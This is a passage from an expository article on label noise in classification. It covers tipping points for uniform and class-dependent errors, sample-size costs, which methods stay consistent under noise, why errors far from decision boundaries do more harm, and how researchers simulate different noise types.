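Concentrated errors are more dangerous. Suppose the wrong labels of each class fall evenly on s other classes. The true label has a share of 1 − ε and each of its s rivals a share of ε/s, and these are equal when

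ε = s/(s + 1).

The tipping point is then 50% if every error in a class takes the same wrong label, 67% if the errors are spread over two wrong labels and 83% if they are spread over five. The total number of classes no longer matters, so even a dataset with a thousand classes can tip at 50%.

Oyen and colleagues checked both formulas on simulated bell-curve data with up to ten classes. They trained a small neural network on 100 examples per class and raised the noise rate in steps of 10 points. Under uniform noise, accuracy on clean test labels held up until roughly the predicted tipping point and then dropped steeply. When all the errors in a class took one wrong label, the drop came at 50%. (Errors that depended on the features could do damage at much lower rates.)

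The formula s/(s + 1) is only reliable for examples whose true class is nearly certain. Oyen and colleagues derive it by assuming, in effect, that the labels of every rival class can turn into the class in question, which need not be true when errors are concentrated. Suppose a blurred photograph shows a heron with probability 60%, a crane with 30% and an egret with 10%, and that 40% of herons are labelled "crane", 40% of cranes "egret" and 40% of egrets "heron". The formula puts the tipping point at 50%, but 40% noise is already enough to change the best guess from heron to crane, because the probability of the label "heron" is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40% and that of "crane" is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 42%. Under 40% uniform noise, "heron" would stay ahead, with 44% against 32%.

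Toner shows that under this kind of next-class noise, the most probable class stays on top only if its posterior is at least (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) times that of the runner-up. This factor is 1.33 at a noise rate of 20%, 3 at 40% and 5.5 at 45%. (In the two-group example the factor at 40% is 5 rather than 3, because class 0 loses none of its own labels.) Toner also proves that, among types of noise with a single transition matrix, only uniform noise below (c − 1)/c keeps the most probable class on top for every possible dataset. Any other matrix changes the ideal decision at some degree of overlap.

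So the harm from class-dependent noise below the tipping point depends on how many ambiguous examples a dataset contains, and the standard image collections seem to contain few. No classifier can be more accurate than the average posterior of the most probable class, so the best published accuracy is a lower bound on that average. Toner cites accuracies of 99.5% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 94.6% for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Toner also reviewed 211 experiments in 11 papers and concludes that the added noise left the most probable class unchanged in all but three experiments, which used a noise rate of 60%.

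That conclusion is approximate. Toner concedes that researchers have reused the same test pictures for years, which may inflate the scores, and a minority of pictures could be ambiguous despite the high average. But if the conclusion is roughly right, the noise did not change which classifier was ideal in nearly all of these experiments, and most of the lost accuracy must have come from imperfect learning.

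### The cost in training examples

An ideal classifier uses the exact noisy posterior, but a real algorithm has to estimate it from a limited number of examples. This gets harder as the noise rate rises, even if the best boundary does not change.

Angluin and Laird calculated how much harder. As Diochnos presents their result, it starts from a relation that holds for any two-class classifier under NCAR noise. The classifier disagrees with a recorded label either because it is wrong and the label is right, or because it is right and the label is wrong. Adding the two probabilities gives

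noisy error = ε + (1 − 2ε) · clean error.

A classifier with a lower clean error than another therefore also has a lower expected noisy error. With enough data, an algorithm can find a good classifier by picking the one that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. But noise shrinks the differences between classifiers. If two classifiers' clean errors are 5 points apart, their expected noisy errors are 3 points apart at 20% noise and 1 point apart at 40%. Detecting a difference one fifth the size takes about 25 times as many examples, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

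Angluin and Laird's theorem turns this into a sample size. Suppose an algorithm chooses among N candidate classifiers, one of which is perfect. To bring its clean error below a with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

n ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (a² · (1 − 2ε)²)

training examples. With 1,000 candidates, a = 10% and δ = 5%, that is about 5,900 examples at 20% noise, 53,000 at 40% and 212,000 at 45%. As ε approaches 1/2, the number grows without limit.

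These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. Diochnos notes that Laird later found a better bound, which grows with 1/a instead of 1/a². Versions for infinitely many candidates still include the factor (1 − 2ε)^(−2), because noise shrinks the differences between classifiers.

The algorithm doesn't need the noise rate ε in advance. A perfect candidate disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of exactly ε, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates estimates ε. This works only because the theorem assumes a perfect candidate exists. When classes overlap, the lowest disagreement rate includes both the Bayes classifier's own errors and the label noise.

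Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the relation between clean and noisy error for c classes, where the factor 1 − 2ε becomes 1 − cε/(c − 1). They use it to justify stopping a neural network's training when its accuracy on held-out *noisy* labels starts to fall, which removes the need for a clean held-out set. The theoretical justification covers only uniform noise, but the method also worked in their experiments with other types.

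### Methods that recover and methods that don't

Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, apply the same relation to excess error, meaning the error a classifier makes beyond that of the Bayes classifier. Under NCAR noise with two classes,

clean excess error = noisy excess error / (1 − 2ε).

A method is consistent if its error approaches the lowest possible error as its training set grows. Under NCAR noise at any rate below 1/2, a method that approaches the lowest possible error on the noisy labels also does so on the true labels. A method that is consistent for any data distribution therefore remains consistent under this noise.

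Nearest-neighbour classification is such a method. It gives a new case the majority label among the k training examples most similar to it. In a region where all the true labels are the same and 20% of the recorded ones are wrong, a single neighbour gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. The majority of 5 neighbours is wrong 5.8% of the time, and the majority of 25 is wrong 0.04% of the time. Cannings and colleagues show that the method remains consistent if k grows with the dataset, but more slowly. With five features and well-chosen values of k, they find that 10% NCAR noise raises the excess error by about 22% in the limit of large datasets.

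Their result seems to contradict a 1997 analysis by Okamoto and Nobuhiro, in which nearest-neighbour classifiers did poorly under label noise. Cannings and colleagues explain that the older study considered small problems and small values of k. So how robust a method appears under one type of noise can depend on a single setting, such as k.

They obtain a similar result for support vector machines, which look for a boundary that keeps the training examples on the correct side and some distance away. The version they study, which allows curved boundaries, stays consistent under NCAR noise if the features are bounded and the researcher relaxes the penalty on complicated boundaries at the right rate as the data grow.

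Linear discriminant analysis is less robust. It assumes that each class follows a bell curve with the same spread, estimates the classes' shares, means and common spread from the labelled data, and calculates a straight boundary from them. It works extremely well when the assumption is true and the labels are clean. But NCAR noise turns each *observed* class into a mixture of two bell curves, so the assumption behind the calculation no longer holds.

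Cannings and colleagues give an example with two features in which 90% of cases belong to class 0 and 10% to class 1. The class means are −1 and +1 on the first feature, and 30% of the labels are wrong. The Bayes classifier has its boundary at 1.10 and an error of 7.0%. With 30% noise, most of the examples labelled 1 are in fact 0s, because 30% of the large class outnumbers 70% of the small one. By their formula, linear discriminant analysis ends up with a boundary at 2.02 and an error of 8.6%, however much data it is trained on. The increase in error looks small only because class 1 is rare, and the share of true 1s that the classifier finds falls from 46% to 16%.

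Lachenbruch showed in 1966 that when the two classes are equally common, the distortions cancel by symmetry and the boundary stays correct. Linear discriminant analysis would keep its 84.1% in the two-group example. Cannings and colleagues consider this robustness very much the exception. For each combination of unequal class shares and noise rate, they find only one distance between the class means at which the method still gets the boundary right.

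Boosting, which combines many weak classifiers into a weighted vote, can fail badly under NCAR noise. Many boosting algorithms choose the weights by minimising a convex penalty, which is large for confident wrong answers and approaches zero for confident right ones. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, prove that for any such penalty and any nonzero noise rate below 1/2, there is a simple dataset that a booster using that penalty learns perfectly from clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on noisy ones.

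Their dataset has four examples, all of class +1, with two features each. One lies at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The classifier gives each feature a weight and predicts +1 if the weighted sum is positive, so putting all the weight on the first feature classifies every example correctly. With label noise, some copies of the example at (1, 0) carry the label −1. Because the first feature is so large there, a large weight on it produces confident errors on those copies, which incur a large penalty. This limits the first weight. The example at (γ, 5γ) meanwhile pushes the second weight up, which makes the sum negative for the two examples at (γ, −γ).

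With γ = 0.05, 10% noise and AdaBoost's penalty e^(−z), the best weights are about 1.27 and 2.01. The two examples at (γ, −γ) get a sum of 0.05 × (1.27 − 2.01) = −0.037, so the classifier labels both −1, and its accuracy is 50%. Long and Servedio show that the usual precautions of stopping training early or limiting the size of the weights don't prevent this.

Every example in this dataset still has the label +1 with 90% probability, so the Bayes classifier for the noisy labels makes no mistakes. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, therefore blame the restriction to weighted sums of the features, not the convex penalty or boosting. They designed an algorithm that follows the same boosting recipe but can also build other kinds of classifiers. On the same data, it fails when it has to build a weighted sum but finds the Bayes classifier when it builds decision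 trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio had already written that their proof exploits the linear form, which forces a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large ones, and that boosting algorithms of a different design can tolerate the noise. Mansour and colleagues mainly correct the broad claim that later papers took from the theorem. The lesson for measuring robustness is that a classifier needs enough flexibility to represent the noisy posterior as well as the right boundary.

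One response to the theorem was to look for a penalty that NCAR noise cannot affect. Van Rooyen and colleagues found one in 2015, the "unhinged" loss 1 − z. If the size of the weights is limited, minimising this loss makes them point towards the average of the training examples, after reversing the sign of those labelled −1. NCAR noise multiplies the length of this average by 1 − 2ε but doesn't change its direction, so the classifier stays the same, which is perfect robustness by the definition of deterioration. But in *The perils of being unhinged*, Long and Servedio (2021) constructed another small dataset that a straight line can classify perfectly, and on which a classifier trained with the unhinged loss gets half the cases wrong even with clean labels. They add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data.

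## Why it matters where in feature space the errors fall

So far, every member of a class has had the same chance of a wrong label. Under NNAR noise, the flip rates become functions of the features, ρ0(x) and ρ1(x), and the formula for the noisy posterior applies at each point separately:

P(Ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x)) · p(x) + ρ0(x).

When label noise is not at random, whether the best decision boundary moves depends on where the errors fall and which class they affect. Errors can cluster near the boundary without moving it, and errors far from the boundary can do more damage than those close to it.

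### Errors that crowd around the boundary without moving it

Suppose that at any given point both classes flip at the same rate ρ(x), although the rate differs from point to point. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the formula gives

P(Ỹ = 1 | x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ(x)) · (p(x) − 1/2).

This is the NCAR formula with ρ(x) in place of ε. If ρ(x) is below 1/2 everywhere, the noise never changes which class is more probable, so the best boundary doesn't move. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove this for any two-class data, including overlapping classes. They also show that a classifier's clean excess error is at most its noisy excess error divided by 1 − 2ρ_max, where ρ_max is the highest flip rate at any point. If ρ_max is below 1/2, a method that is consistent for any data distribution therefore remains consistent under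 this noise, as it does under NCAR noise.

The earlier two-group example has two equally common classes, centred on −1 and +1. If each label within 0.93 of the boundary flips with a probability of 45% and no others flip, about 20% of all labels are wrong. The best boundary is still 0, and the ideal classifier still gets 84.1% right.

However, the errors weaken the signal where they fall. At x = 0.5, 73% of the examples are 1s. Under 20% NCAR noise, 64% of the labels there would be 1, but with the noise in this example only 52.3% are. To find out which label is more common near that point, an algorithm needs roughly 100 times as many examples as with clean labels, compared with about three times as many under NCAR noise.

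An experiment by Menon and colleagues shows this loss of accuracy on real images. They took handwritten 6s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits, and kept only the images that a straight boundary separates with a margin. Then they flipped training labels with a probability that rose towards 50% near that boundary, and scored the classifiers on clean labels. Ridge regression, a simple linear model, got 98.7% right when 16% of the training labels were wrong, 94.5% at 30%, 82.6% at 39% and 68.7% at 45%, although the best boundary was the same throughout. Isotron, which also learns how the label probabilities change with distance from the boundary, got 80.9% at the highest noise rate, so part of the loss came from the choice of method.

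With more than two classes, the condition for an unmoved boundary is stricter. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, prove that noise leaves the ideal decision unchanged for every possible dataset only if the errors at each point are spread evenly over all the wrong classes, at a rate that may vary from point to point but stays below (c − 1)/c for c classes. This extends Toner's result for noise with a single transition matrix. If the classes don't overlap, it is enough that the true label is more common than any single wrong one at every point.

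An unchanged decision boundary protects only plain accuracy. Suppose a clinic wants to flag every patient whose probability of disease is above 10%, because missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. Menon and colleagues show that when both classes flip at the rate ρ(x), a cut-off of t on the clean posterior corresponds to t + ρ(x)(1 − 2t) on the noisy one, so only t = 1/2 stays the same at every flip rate. The clinic's cut-off stays at 10% for patients whose labels are always right but becomes 34% for patients with a 30% flip rate. Under class-dependent noise, a single corrected cut-off could fix this, but here the clinic would need to know the flip rate for every kind of patient.

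Noise that varies with the features can also change how examples rank by their probability of being a 1, whereas class-dependent noise preserves that ranking. If 40% of the labels beyond x = 2 flip and no others do, an example at x = 1 has an 88% chance of being labelled 1 and one at x = 2.5 has only a 60% chance, although the second is more likely to truly be a 1.

Menon and colleagues describe a type of noise, called boundary-consistent, that preserves the ranking. The flip rates are highest where the two classes are equally likely, and they fall or stay level on either side. The gap ρ1(x) − ρ0(x) must not grow as class 1 becomes more probable, which is always true when both classes flip at the same rate. If the two flip rates add up to less than 1 everywhere, an algorithm that learns to rank the noisy labels well also ranks the true ones well.

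### One-sided errors near the boundary and far from it

When the two flip rates differ at a point, the decision there can change. Cannings and colleagues give the exact condition. Where class 1 is the more probable class and the flip rates add up to less than 1, the decision survives if

ρ1(x) − ρ0(x) < (2p(x) − 1) · (1 − ρ0(x) − ρ1(x)).

The same holds for class 0 with the roles reversed. If the classes don't overlap, p(x) is 1 and the condition reduces to ρ1(x) < 1/2, whatever ρ0(x) is. If they do overlap, the right-hand side shrinks to zero at the boundary, so a small imbalance is enough to change the decision there. In the two-group example, suppose only true 1s are mislabeled. The decision changes once 9% of the 1s are mislabeled at x = 0.1, 43% at x = 1, and 49% at x = 2.

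This suggests that errors near the boundary do the most harm. One test is to keep the overall noise rate at 20% and put all the errors on true 1s, so that 40% of them are labelled 0. When those 40% were chosen purely at random, the best boundary for the noisy labels was 0.80 and clean accuracy was 77.1%.

Relabeling the 40% of true 1s that lie just to the right of 0, between 0 and 1.15, leaves every example in that range with the label 0 and moves the boundary to 1.15. The classifier then gets 98.4% of the true 0s right but only 44.1% of the true 1s, for an overall accuracy of 71.3%.

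If we instead relabel the 40% of 1s farthest from the boundary, which are all the 1s beyond 1.25, a classifier that follows the labels predicts 1 only between 0 and 1.25. It again gets 44.1% of the true 1s right, but now only 85.3% of the true 0s, and its accuracy falls to 64.7%.

Both patterns make the classifier misclassify the same number of additional 1s, but they differ in how many 0s they correct. The shifted boundary correctly classifies the 0s between 0 and 1.15, which make up 14.3% of the class and which the original boundary got wrong. Only 1.2% of the 0s lie beyond 1.25, so changing the decision there corrects very few. In general, changing the decision at a point x causes a net loss of a share |2p(x) − 1| of the examples there, which is almost none of them at the boundary and almost all of them far away.

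Errors far from the boundary are not always worse than errors near it. Both patterns relabel every 1 in a region, although fewer errors would have changed the decision. Suppose each point has just enough errors to give the wrong class a majority. A share p(x) − 1/2 of the labels at that point is then wrong, and the classifier's clean accuracy there falls by 2p(x) − 1, which is twice that share. This ratio is the same at any distance from the boundary. In the two-group example, errors of this kind in 17.1% of all labels make 0 the majority label everywhere and reduce clean accuracy to 50%.

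No pattern of label noise can make the ideal classifier, the one with the lowest error on the noisy labels, lose more than two correct answers per wrong label. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, any classifier's error on the clean labels and its error on the noisy labels differ by at most ε. The ideal classifier's noisy error is no higher than that of the Bayes classifier for the clean labels, so its clean error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at most 2ε. At a noise rate of 20%, the ideal classifier can lose between 0 and 40 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the pattern.

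### Natural errors and harmful errors

The claim that errors near the boundary arise naturally, because ambiguous cases are hard to label, is easily confused with the claim that these errors are the most harmful kind.

Human labellers plausibly make more mistakes on examples that are intrinsically hard. Menon and colleagues call boundary-consistent noise a reasonable model of human annotation for this reason, and Oyen and colleagues likewise expect errors when a cancer patient's biomarkers contradict each other or when a photograph is blurry. However, neither paper measures where human errors fall.

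Label errors on hard-to-label cases don't necessarily harm a classifier the most. A case is hard to label when its features fit both classes, so a classifier that picks the wrong class there loses little accuracy. In the two-group example, relabelling the nearest 1s did less damage than relabelling the farthest ones.

Statisticians had evidence of this long before the current terms existed. Lachenbruch studied evenly spread errors in 1966 and, in 1974, models in which the errors depend on the features. Chhikara and McKeon (1982), in *Linear Discriminant Analysis with Misallocation in Training Samples*, describe and extend his work. Their motivation was mapping crops from satellite data, where analysts labeled each training sample from an image of the area, using the same spectral measurements that the classifier would later use. They considered random errors unrealistic in this setting.

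Under complete separation, one of Lachenbruch's models, each example gets the label of the nearer class mean. In the two-group example, this labels everything to the right of 0 as 1 and everything to the left as 0. This mislabels 15.9% of the examples, but the boundary stays at 0. The classes also no longer overlap in the recorded data, which makes the boundary easier to find. According to Chhikara and McKeon, such errors reduce the spread within each labelled group, and in Lachenbruch's simulations this could make the expected error lower than with correct labels.

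Cannings and colleagues proved that imperfect labels can improve nearest-neighbour classification in certain circumstances, and they believed this was the first formal result of its kind.

Chhikara and McKeon also compared random and non-random errors for linear discriminant analysis. One of their cases matches the two-group example, with two equally common, normally distributed groups a distance of 2 apart. In this case, 40% of one class was mislabelled and none of the other. With random errors and a very large training set, accuracy was 70.0%. In a second model, half of the class members beyond a threshold on the side facing the other class were mislabelled, and accuracy was 73.8%. In a third, the chance of an error rose steadily with an example's distance from its class mean towards the other class, and accuracy was 77.5%. Linear discriminant analysis thus did better when the errors were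 concentrated among the examples that most resembled the other class.

We can apply the same kind of calculation to the near and far relabelling above and compare the results with the ideal classifier. In each row except the first, 40% of the true 1s are labelled 0, so the noise rate is 20%.

| True 1s with the wrong label | Accuracy of the ideal classifier for the noisy labels | Accuracy of linear discriminant analysis |
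|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| A random 40% | 77.1% | 70.0% |
| The 40% just right of the boundary | 71.3% | 74.1% |
| The 40% farthest from the boundary | 64.7% | 50.5% |

Errors far from the boundary do the most damage to both the ideal classifier and linear discriminant analysis. Errors near the boundary do more damage than random errors to the ideal classifier, but less to linear discriminant analysis.

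Linear discriminant analysis uses only each group's share, mean and spread. A 1 near the boundary is similar to a 0, so mislabeling it as one changes the mean and spread of the 0s only a little. Mislabeling the most extreme 1s pulls the mean of the supposed 0s far to the right, and the two groups then overlap almost completely. With so little difference between them, the method classifies nearly everything as a 0. A robustness test that used only errors near the boundary would therefore overstate the robustness of linear discriminant analysis.

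### Five shapes of noise on simulated data

Oyen and colleagues also tested the effect of location, using the simulated data and the small neural network with which they had checked the tipping points. The data had two features, and some classes overlapped while others were easy to separate. Because they had made the data themselves, they knew the clean posterior at every point and could use it to decide which labels to change. They did this in five ways:

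| Name | Examples most likely to get a wrong label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform-x | All equally likely | Drawn in proportion to the posteriors of the other classes |
| Resampling | Those whose own class has a low posterior | Drawn in proportion to the posteriors of the other classes |
| Inverse resampling | Those whose own class has a high posterior | Drawn in proportion to the posteriors of the other classes |
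| GapMin | Those whose own class is least far ahead of its strongest rival | The strongest rival |
| GapMax | Those whose own class is farthest ahead of its strongest rival | The strongest rival |

GapMin and resampling concentrate the errors near the boundaries between classes, while GapMax and inverse resampling concentrate them far from those boundaries, among the examples that should be easiest to label.

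The features stayed the same in every trial and only the labels changed. The network had two hidden layers of ten units each. At each noise rate, Oyen and colleagues trained it from five random starting points and averaged its accuracy on 100 clean test examples per class.

GapMax did the most damage, lowering accuracy significantly at noise rates of only 10% and 20%, far below the tipping points for uniform and class-dependent noise. Uniform-x gave results statistically indistinguishable from those of class-dependent noise, although its choice of new label depends on the features. Oyen and colleagues take this as a sign that what matters is which examples get a wrong label.

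The body of their paper makes clear that the worst errors lie far from the true boundaries and create new, false ones. Relabelling the farthest 1s in the two-group example also added a false boundary, at 1.25. The abstract could easily give the opposite impression, because it says robustness can drop off even at low noise rates "when the noise distribution targets decision boundaries", which sounds like errors beside the boundary. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence that errors in ambiguous cases are the most harmful has misread the abstract.

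The definition of GapMin helps explain why it is comparatively mild. Its formula makes errors most likely for examples on the wrong side of a boundary, where a rival class is more probable than the true one, although Oyen and colleagues describe it as targeting the examples nearest to the boundaries. For these examples, the new label is the most probable rival class, which is also what the Bayes classifier would predict. Some GapMin errors therefore resemble Lachenbruch's complete separation and make the boundary clearer.

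Oyen and colleagues go further and call GapMax the worst case. They argue that errors have the most impact on examples whose true class is farthest ahead of its rivals. This fits the comparison between the nearest and the farthest 1s, but it isn't always true of the ideal classifier. In the two-group example, relabelling the farthest 1s at a noise rate of 20% reduced accuracy to 64.7%, while errors that gave the wrong class a bare majority at each point reduced it to 50% at a noise rate of 17.1%. A real network trained on 100 examples per class would probably not learn such slim majorities, so GapMax may still be close to the worst case in practice.

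Oyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in five dimensions with 10, 30 and 50 classes. GapMax again did the most harm at low noise rates, but the difference between feature-dependent and class-dependent noise appeared to shrink as the number of classes grew.

They also tried two methods designed to cope with label noise. CleanLab removes examples whose labels look wrong, and Co-teaching trains two networks and gives less weight to suspicious examples. With ten classes in two dimensions, both methods helped at a noise rate of 10%. At higher rates, CleanLab made little difference and Co-teaching did worse than ordinary training. In five dimensions, CleanLab sometimes did worse than no correction even at low rates of feature-dependent noise. GapMax is probably hard for such methods because they look for labels that clash with the rest of the data, and under GapMax the typical examples of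 a class are the ones with wrong labels.

These results come from artificial data and a very small network. Still, the experiment shows that a noise rate of 10% or 20% does not guarantee safety, even though the same network withstood much higher rates of evenly spread errors.

### Relative signal strength

The examples so far mix two kinds of damage. In some places the noisy labels favour the wrong class, and more data would not help. In others they still favour the right class, but by such a small margin that an algorithm needs many examples to find out. Zhu and colleagues capture both with one number for each point, which they call relative signal strength. For two classes it is

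(P(Ỹ = 1 | x) − 1/2) / (p(x) − 1/2),

or zero if this ratio is negative. It compares the majority among the noisy labels with the majority among the true ones. A value of 1 means that the noise has not weakened the signal at that point. A value of 0 means that the noisy labels favour the wrong class, or neither.

In the two-group example, 20% NCAR noise gives a relative signal strength of 0.6 everywhere. Flipping 45% of the labels within 0.93 of the boundary gives a strength of 0.1 there and 1 elsewhere. Relabelling the 1s nearest the boundary gives a strength of 0 at positions between 0 and 1.15, and 1 elsewhere. The strength can exceed 1 if the errors increase the majority of the right class.

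With more than two classes, the calculation compares the leading class with each of the others, dividing its lead among the noisy labels by its lead among the true ones, and keeps the lowest ratio. Suppose a photograph certainly shows a crane, but the labels for such photographs are 60% "crane", 30% "heron" and 10% "egret". The true lead over each of the other classes is 1. The noisy lead is 0.3 over "heron" and 0.5 over "egret", so the relative signal strength is 0.3.

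Relative signal strength ignores any change that doesn't affect how far the leading class is ahead. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the clean posteriors of three classes are 5%, 70% and 25%. One kind of noise changes them to 25%, 70% and 5%, and another to 10%, 60% and 30%. The second set is closer to the original by a standard measure of the distance between distributions, but the first has the higher relative signal strength, 0.69 against 0.67, because its leading class is more clearly ahead.

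From this measure, Zhu and colleagues derive limits on how well any method can do. Choose a threshold κ and let q be the share of examples whose relative signal strength is κ or less. For any classifier,

clean excess error ≤ q + noisy excess error / κ.

The first term covers the worst case, in which the classifier misclassifies every example in the weak region. The second term converts the classifier's error on the noisy labels into error on the true labels in the region where the signal is stronger than κ. If an algorithm picks the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels, and the best classifier for the noisy labels is among its candidates, its noisy excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of training examples n grows. The second term therefore approaches zero with enough data, leaving only q.

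They also prove a lower bound. For any method trained only on noisy labels, there is a problem with the same q and κ on which its expected excess error is at least

(1 − 1/c) · q + a term proportional to 1/(κ√n).

The factor 1 − 1/c appears because a method that knew where the true labels could not be learned could guess at random there and be right one time in c. The two bounds nearly match, so no method does much better in the worst case than one that ignores the noise. A method can still do better on a particular dataset if its assumptions about the noise are true.

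The bounds don't rank patterns of noise by the harm they do. In the two-group example, relabelling the nearest 1s leaves 27.1% of all examples without a signal and lowers the ideal classifier's accuracy by about 13 points. Relabelling the farthest 1s leaves fewer examples without a signal, 20.6%, but lowers accuracy by 19 points. The first term of the upper bound counts every example without a signal as a full loss, as if the classifier had been certain to get it right before. That is nearly true far from the boundary, but it greatly overstates the loss close to it.

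Zhu and colleagues then estimated relative signal strength for human labels. They used CIFAR-10N, a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs labelled by people, and chose its noisiest label set, in which 40.2% of the labels are wrong. They described each picture by features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, and trained one linear classifier on these features with the clean labels and another with the noisy ones. They treated the classifiers' predicted probabilities as the clean and noisy posteriors. The region with no signal appeared to cover at most 4% of the test pictures. Despite the high noise rate, the wrong label seems to have been more common than the right one for very few kinds of picture.

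The noisy classifier's accuracy fits this estimate. A linear model trained on the noisiest labels, with no correction for the noise, got 95.7% of the clean test labels right. Trained on a less noisy set, which combines several people's answers, it got 98.7%, so the much higher noise rate lowered accuracy by 3 points. On five of the six sets of human labels that Zhu and colleagues tried, including one for CIFAR-100, this simple approach beat the best specialised methods on a public leaderboard. The exception was the noisiest CIFAR-10 set, where the leading method got 96.3%. Good features probably explain much of this success. When they trained a whole network from scratch on noisy labels, its accuracy fell as the noise rate rose, because it fitted the wrong labels as well as the right ones.

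The 4% figure is a conjecture and could be too low. Both posteriors come from linear classifiers, which can't fit a small pocket of unusual pictures that most people mislabeled. The estimate would smooth such a pocket into its surroundings and count it as having a signal.

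## How each type of noise is simulated

Noise injection starts from a dataset whose labels the researcher trusts. The researcher then has to select the examples to corrupt and choose their new labels, two steps that Sáez treats separately. The trusted labels are rarely perfect. Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, acknowledge that datasets like CIFAR-10 contain mistakes, but treat the labels as clean because the errors they add far outnumber the existing ones.

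### NCAR noise: moving a label or redrawing it

The simplest NCAR procedure takes a clean dataset with c classes and a noise rate ε, and returns the same examples with about a share ε of the labels wrong:

1. For each example, draw a random number between 0 and 1.
2. If the number is below ε, move the label to one of the other c − 1 classes, all equally likely. Otherwise keep it.

Gu and colleagues use this version. Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2020), in *Importance Reweighting for Biquality Learning*, use a different second step. With probability r, they redraw the label from *all* c classes, including the original. One redraw in c returns the original label, so the true noise rate is only

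ε = r(c − 1)/c.

With ten classes, redrawing a fraction r = 20% of the labels uniformly from all classes makes only 18% of them wrong, because some redrawn labels come out correct. Moving the same fraction to other classes makes all 20% wrong. The difference matters most at high rates. At r = 100%, redrawing makes the labels completely random, and the fraction of wrong labels, ε, reaches (c − 1)/c for c classes, which is the tipping point for uniform noise. Redrawing can't go beyond that point, but moving labels can. In a two-class problem, "60% noise" makes 30% of the labels wrong if the researcher redraws them, which leaves the right label in the majority, but 60% wrong if the researcher moves them, which puts the wrong label in the majority.

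The symbols are also easy to misread. In *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning*, the p in the formula for uniform noise is the probability that a label stays correct.

### NAR noise: sampling from a transition matrix

For NAR noise, the inputs are a clean dataset and a transition matrix, and the output is a dataset whose errors follow that matrix:

1. For each example, find the row of the matrix for its true class.
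2. Draw the observed label with the probabilities in that row.

Pair flipping uses a transition matrix in which each row has 1 − ε on the diagonal, ε in one other cell and zeros elsewhere, so all the mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (Eisenbürger, Otten et al., 2024) applies it at rates up to 60%. Above 50%, more of a class's examples have the wrong label than the correct one.

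A more realistic matrix can come from a classifier's mistakes. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* (2020) trains a network on clean images, counts how often it confuses each class with each other class on the test set, and uses the table of counts as the transition matrix. If the network mistakes 8% of cranes for herons and 2% for egrets, crane labels are changed to heron four times as often as to egret. To reach a higher noise rate, a researcher can multiply the off-diagonal entries by a common factor and lower the diagonal to match.

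### NNAR noise from boundaries, neighbours and subgroups

NNAR noise requires a rule that links errors to features. Nodet and colleagues base theirs on closeness to a decision boundary. Their inputs are a clean two-class dataset and a setting θ between 0 and 1:

1. Train a classifier on all the clean data. Let f(x) be its predicted probability of class 1.
2. For each example, calculate r(x) = 1 − θ · |1 − 2f(x)|^(1/θ).
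3. With probability r(x), redraw the label evenly from the two classes. Otherwise keep it.

Half of the redraws return the original label, so the chance of an error is r(x)/2. This chance is 50% on the boundary for any θ and falls to (1 − θ)/2 where the classifier is certain, which is still 25% at θ = 0.5. Nodet and colleagues use θ as a proxy for label quality, but some labels near the boundary flip even at θ = 1.

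Labels in both classes flip at the same rate here, and the rate reaches 1/2 only on the boundary, so by the result of Menon and colleagues the ideal boundary does not move. This procedure can test how well a classifier learns from a weak signal near the boundary, but not from labels that are wrong more often than right.

Ponti, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Data Quality with Training Dynamics of Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, get by without a boundary classifier. They take a clean dataset, a number of neighbours k, a swap probability and a target noise rate:

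1. For each example, find its k nearest neighbours and keep those with a different label.
2. Pick one of these at random and, with the chosen probability, exchange the two labels.
3. Repeat until the dataset has the target share of wrong labels.

Which neighbours are nearest depends on how distance is measured. Ponti and colleagues rescale every numerical feature to between 0 and 1 and turn each category into a yes/no feature. A different scaling would give different neighbours and therefore different errors.

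Errors can also depend on a single recorded fact. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, a benchmark for tables of data about people, flip labels by the rule

P(label flips) = p if feature j has the value v, and 0 otherwise.

In their hypertension data, for example, the feature is poverty, because poor people may have less access to an accurate diagnosis. Variants require two conditions at once or either of two. In another variant, the flip rate changes with the age of the record:

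p(t) = p_min + (p_max − p_min) · |t − t_ref| / (t_max − t_min).

If the records span ten years and the error rate rises linearly from 5% for the newest to 25% for the oldest, a four-year-old record has a 13% chance of an error. Subgroup errors don't have to be near a boundary.

### NNAR noise for images

For images, a rule based on similarity needs a measure of how much a picture resembles pictures of another class. *Label Noise Types and Their Effects on Deep Learning* measures this in the features that a network learns. A network trained in the usual way packs each class into a small region, which hides the resemblances, so the procedure adds a second network:

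1. Train a "teacher" network on the clean images.
2. Soften its predictions by dividing its raw scores z by a temperature T, so that class k gets the probability e^(z_k/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T).
3. Train a "student" network of the same size on a mixture of the true labels and the softened predictions.
4. Find the images about which the student is least certain, and change their labels to the classes they resemble.

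For instance, raw scores of 6, 3 and 0 give probabilities of 95%, 5% and 0.2% at T = 1, but 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 3. The higher T makes the resemblance to the second class much easier to see.

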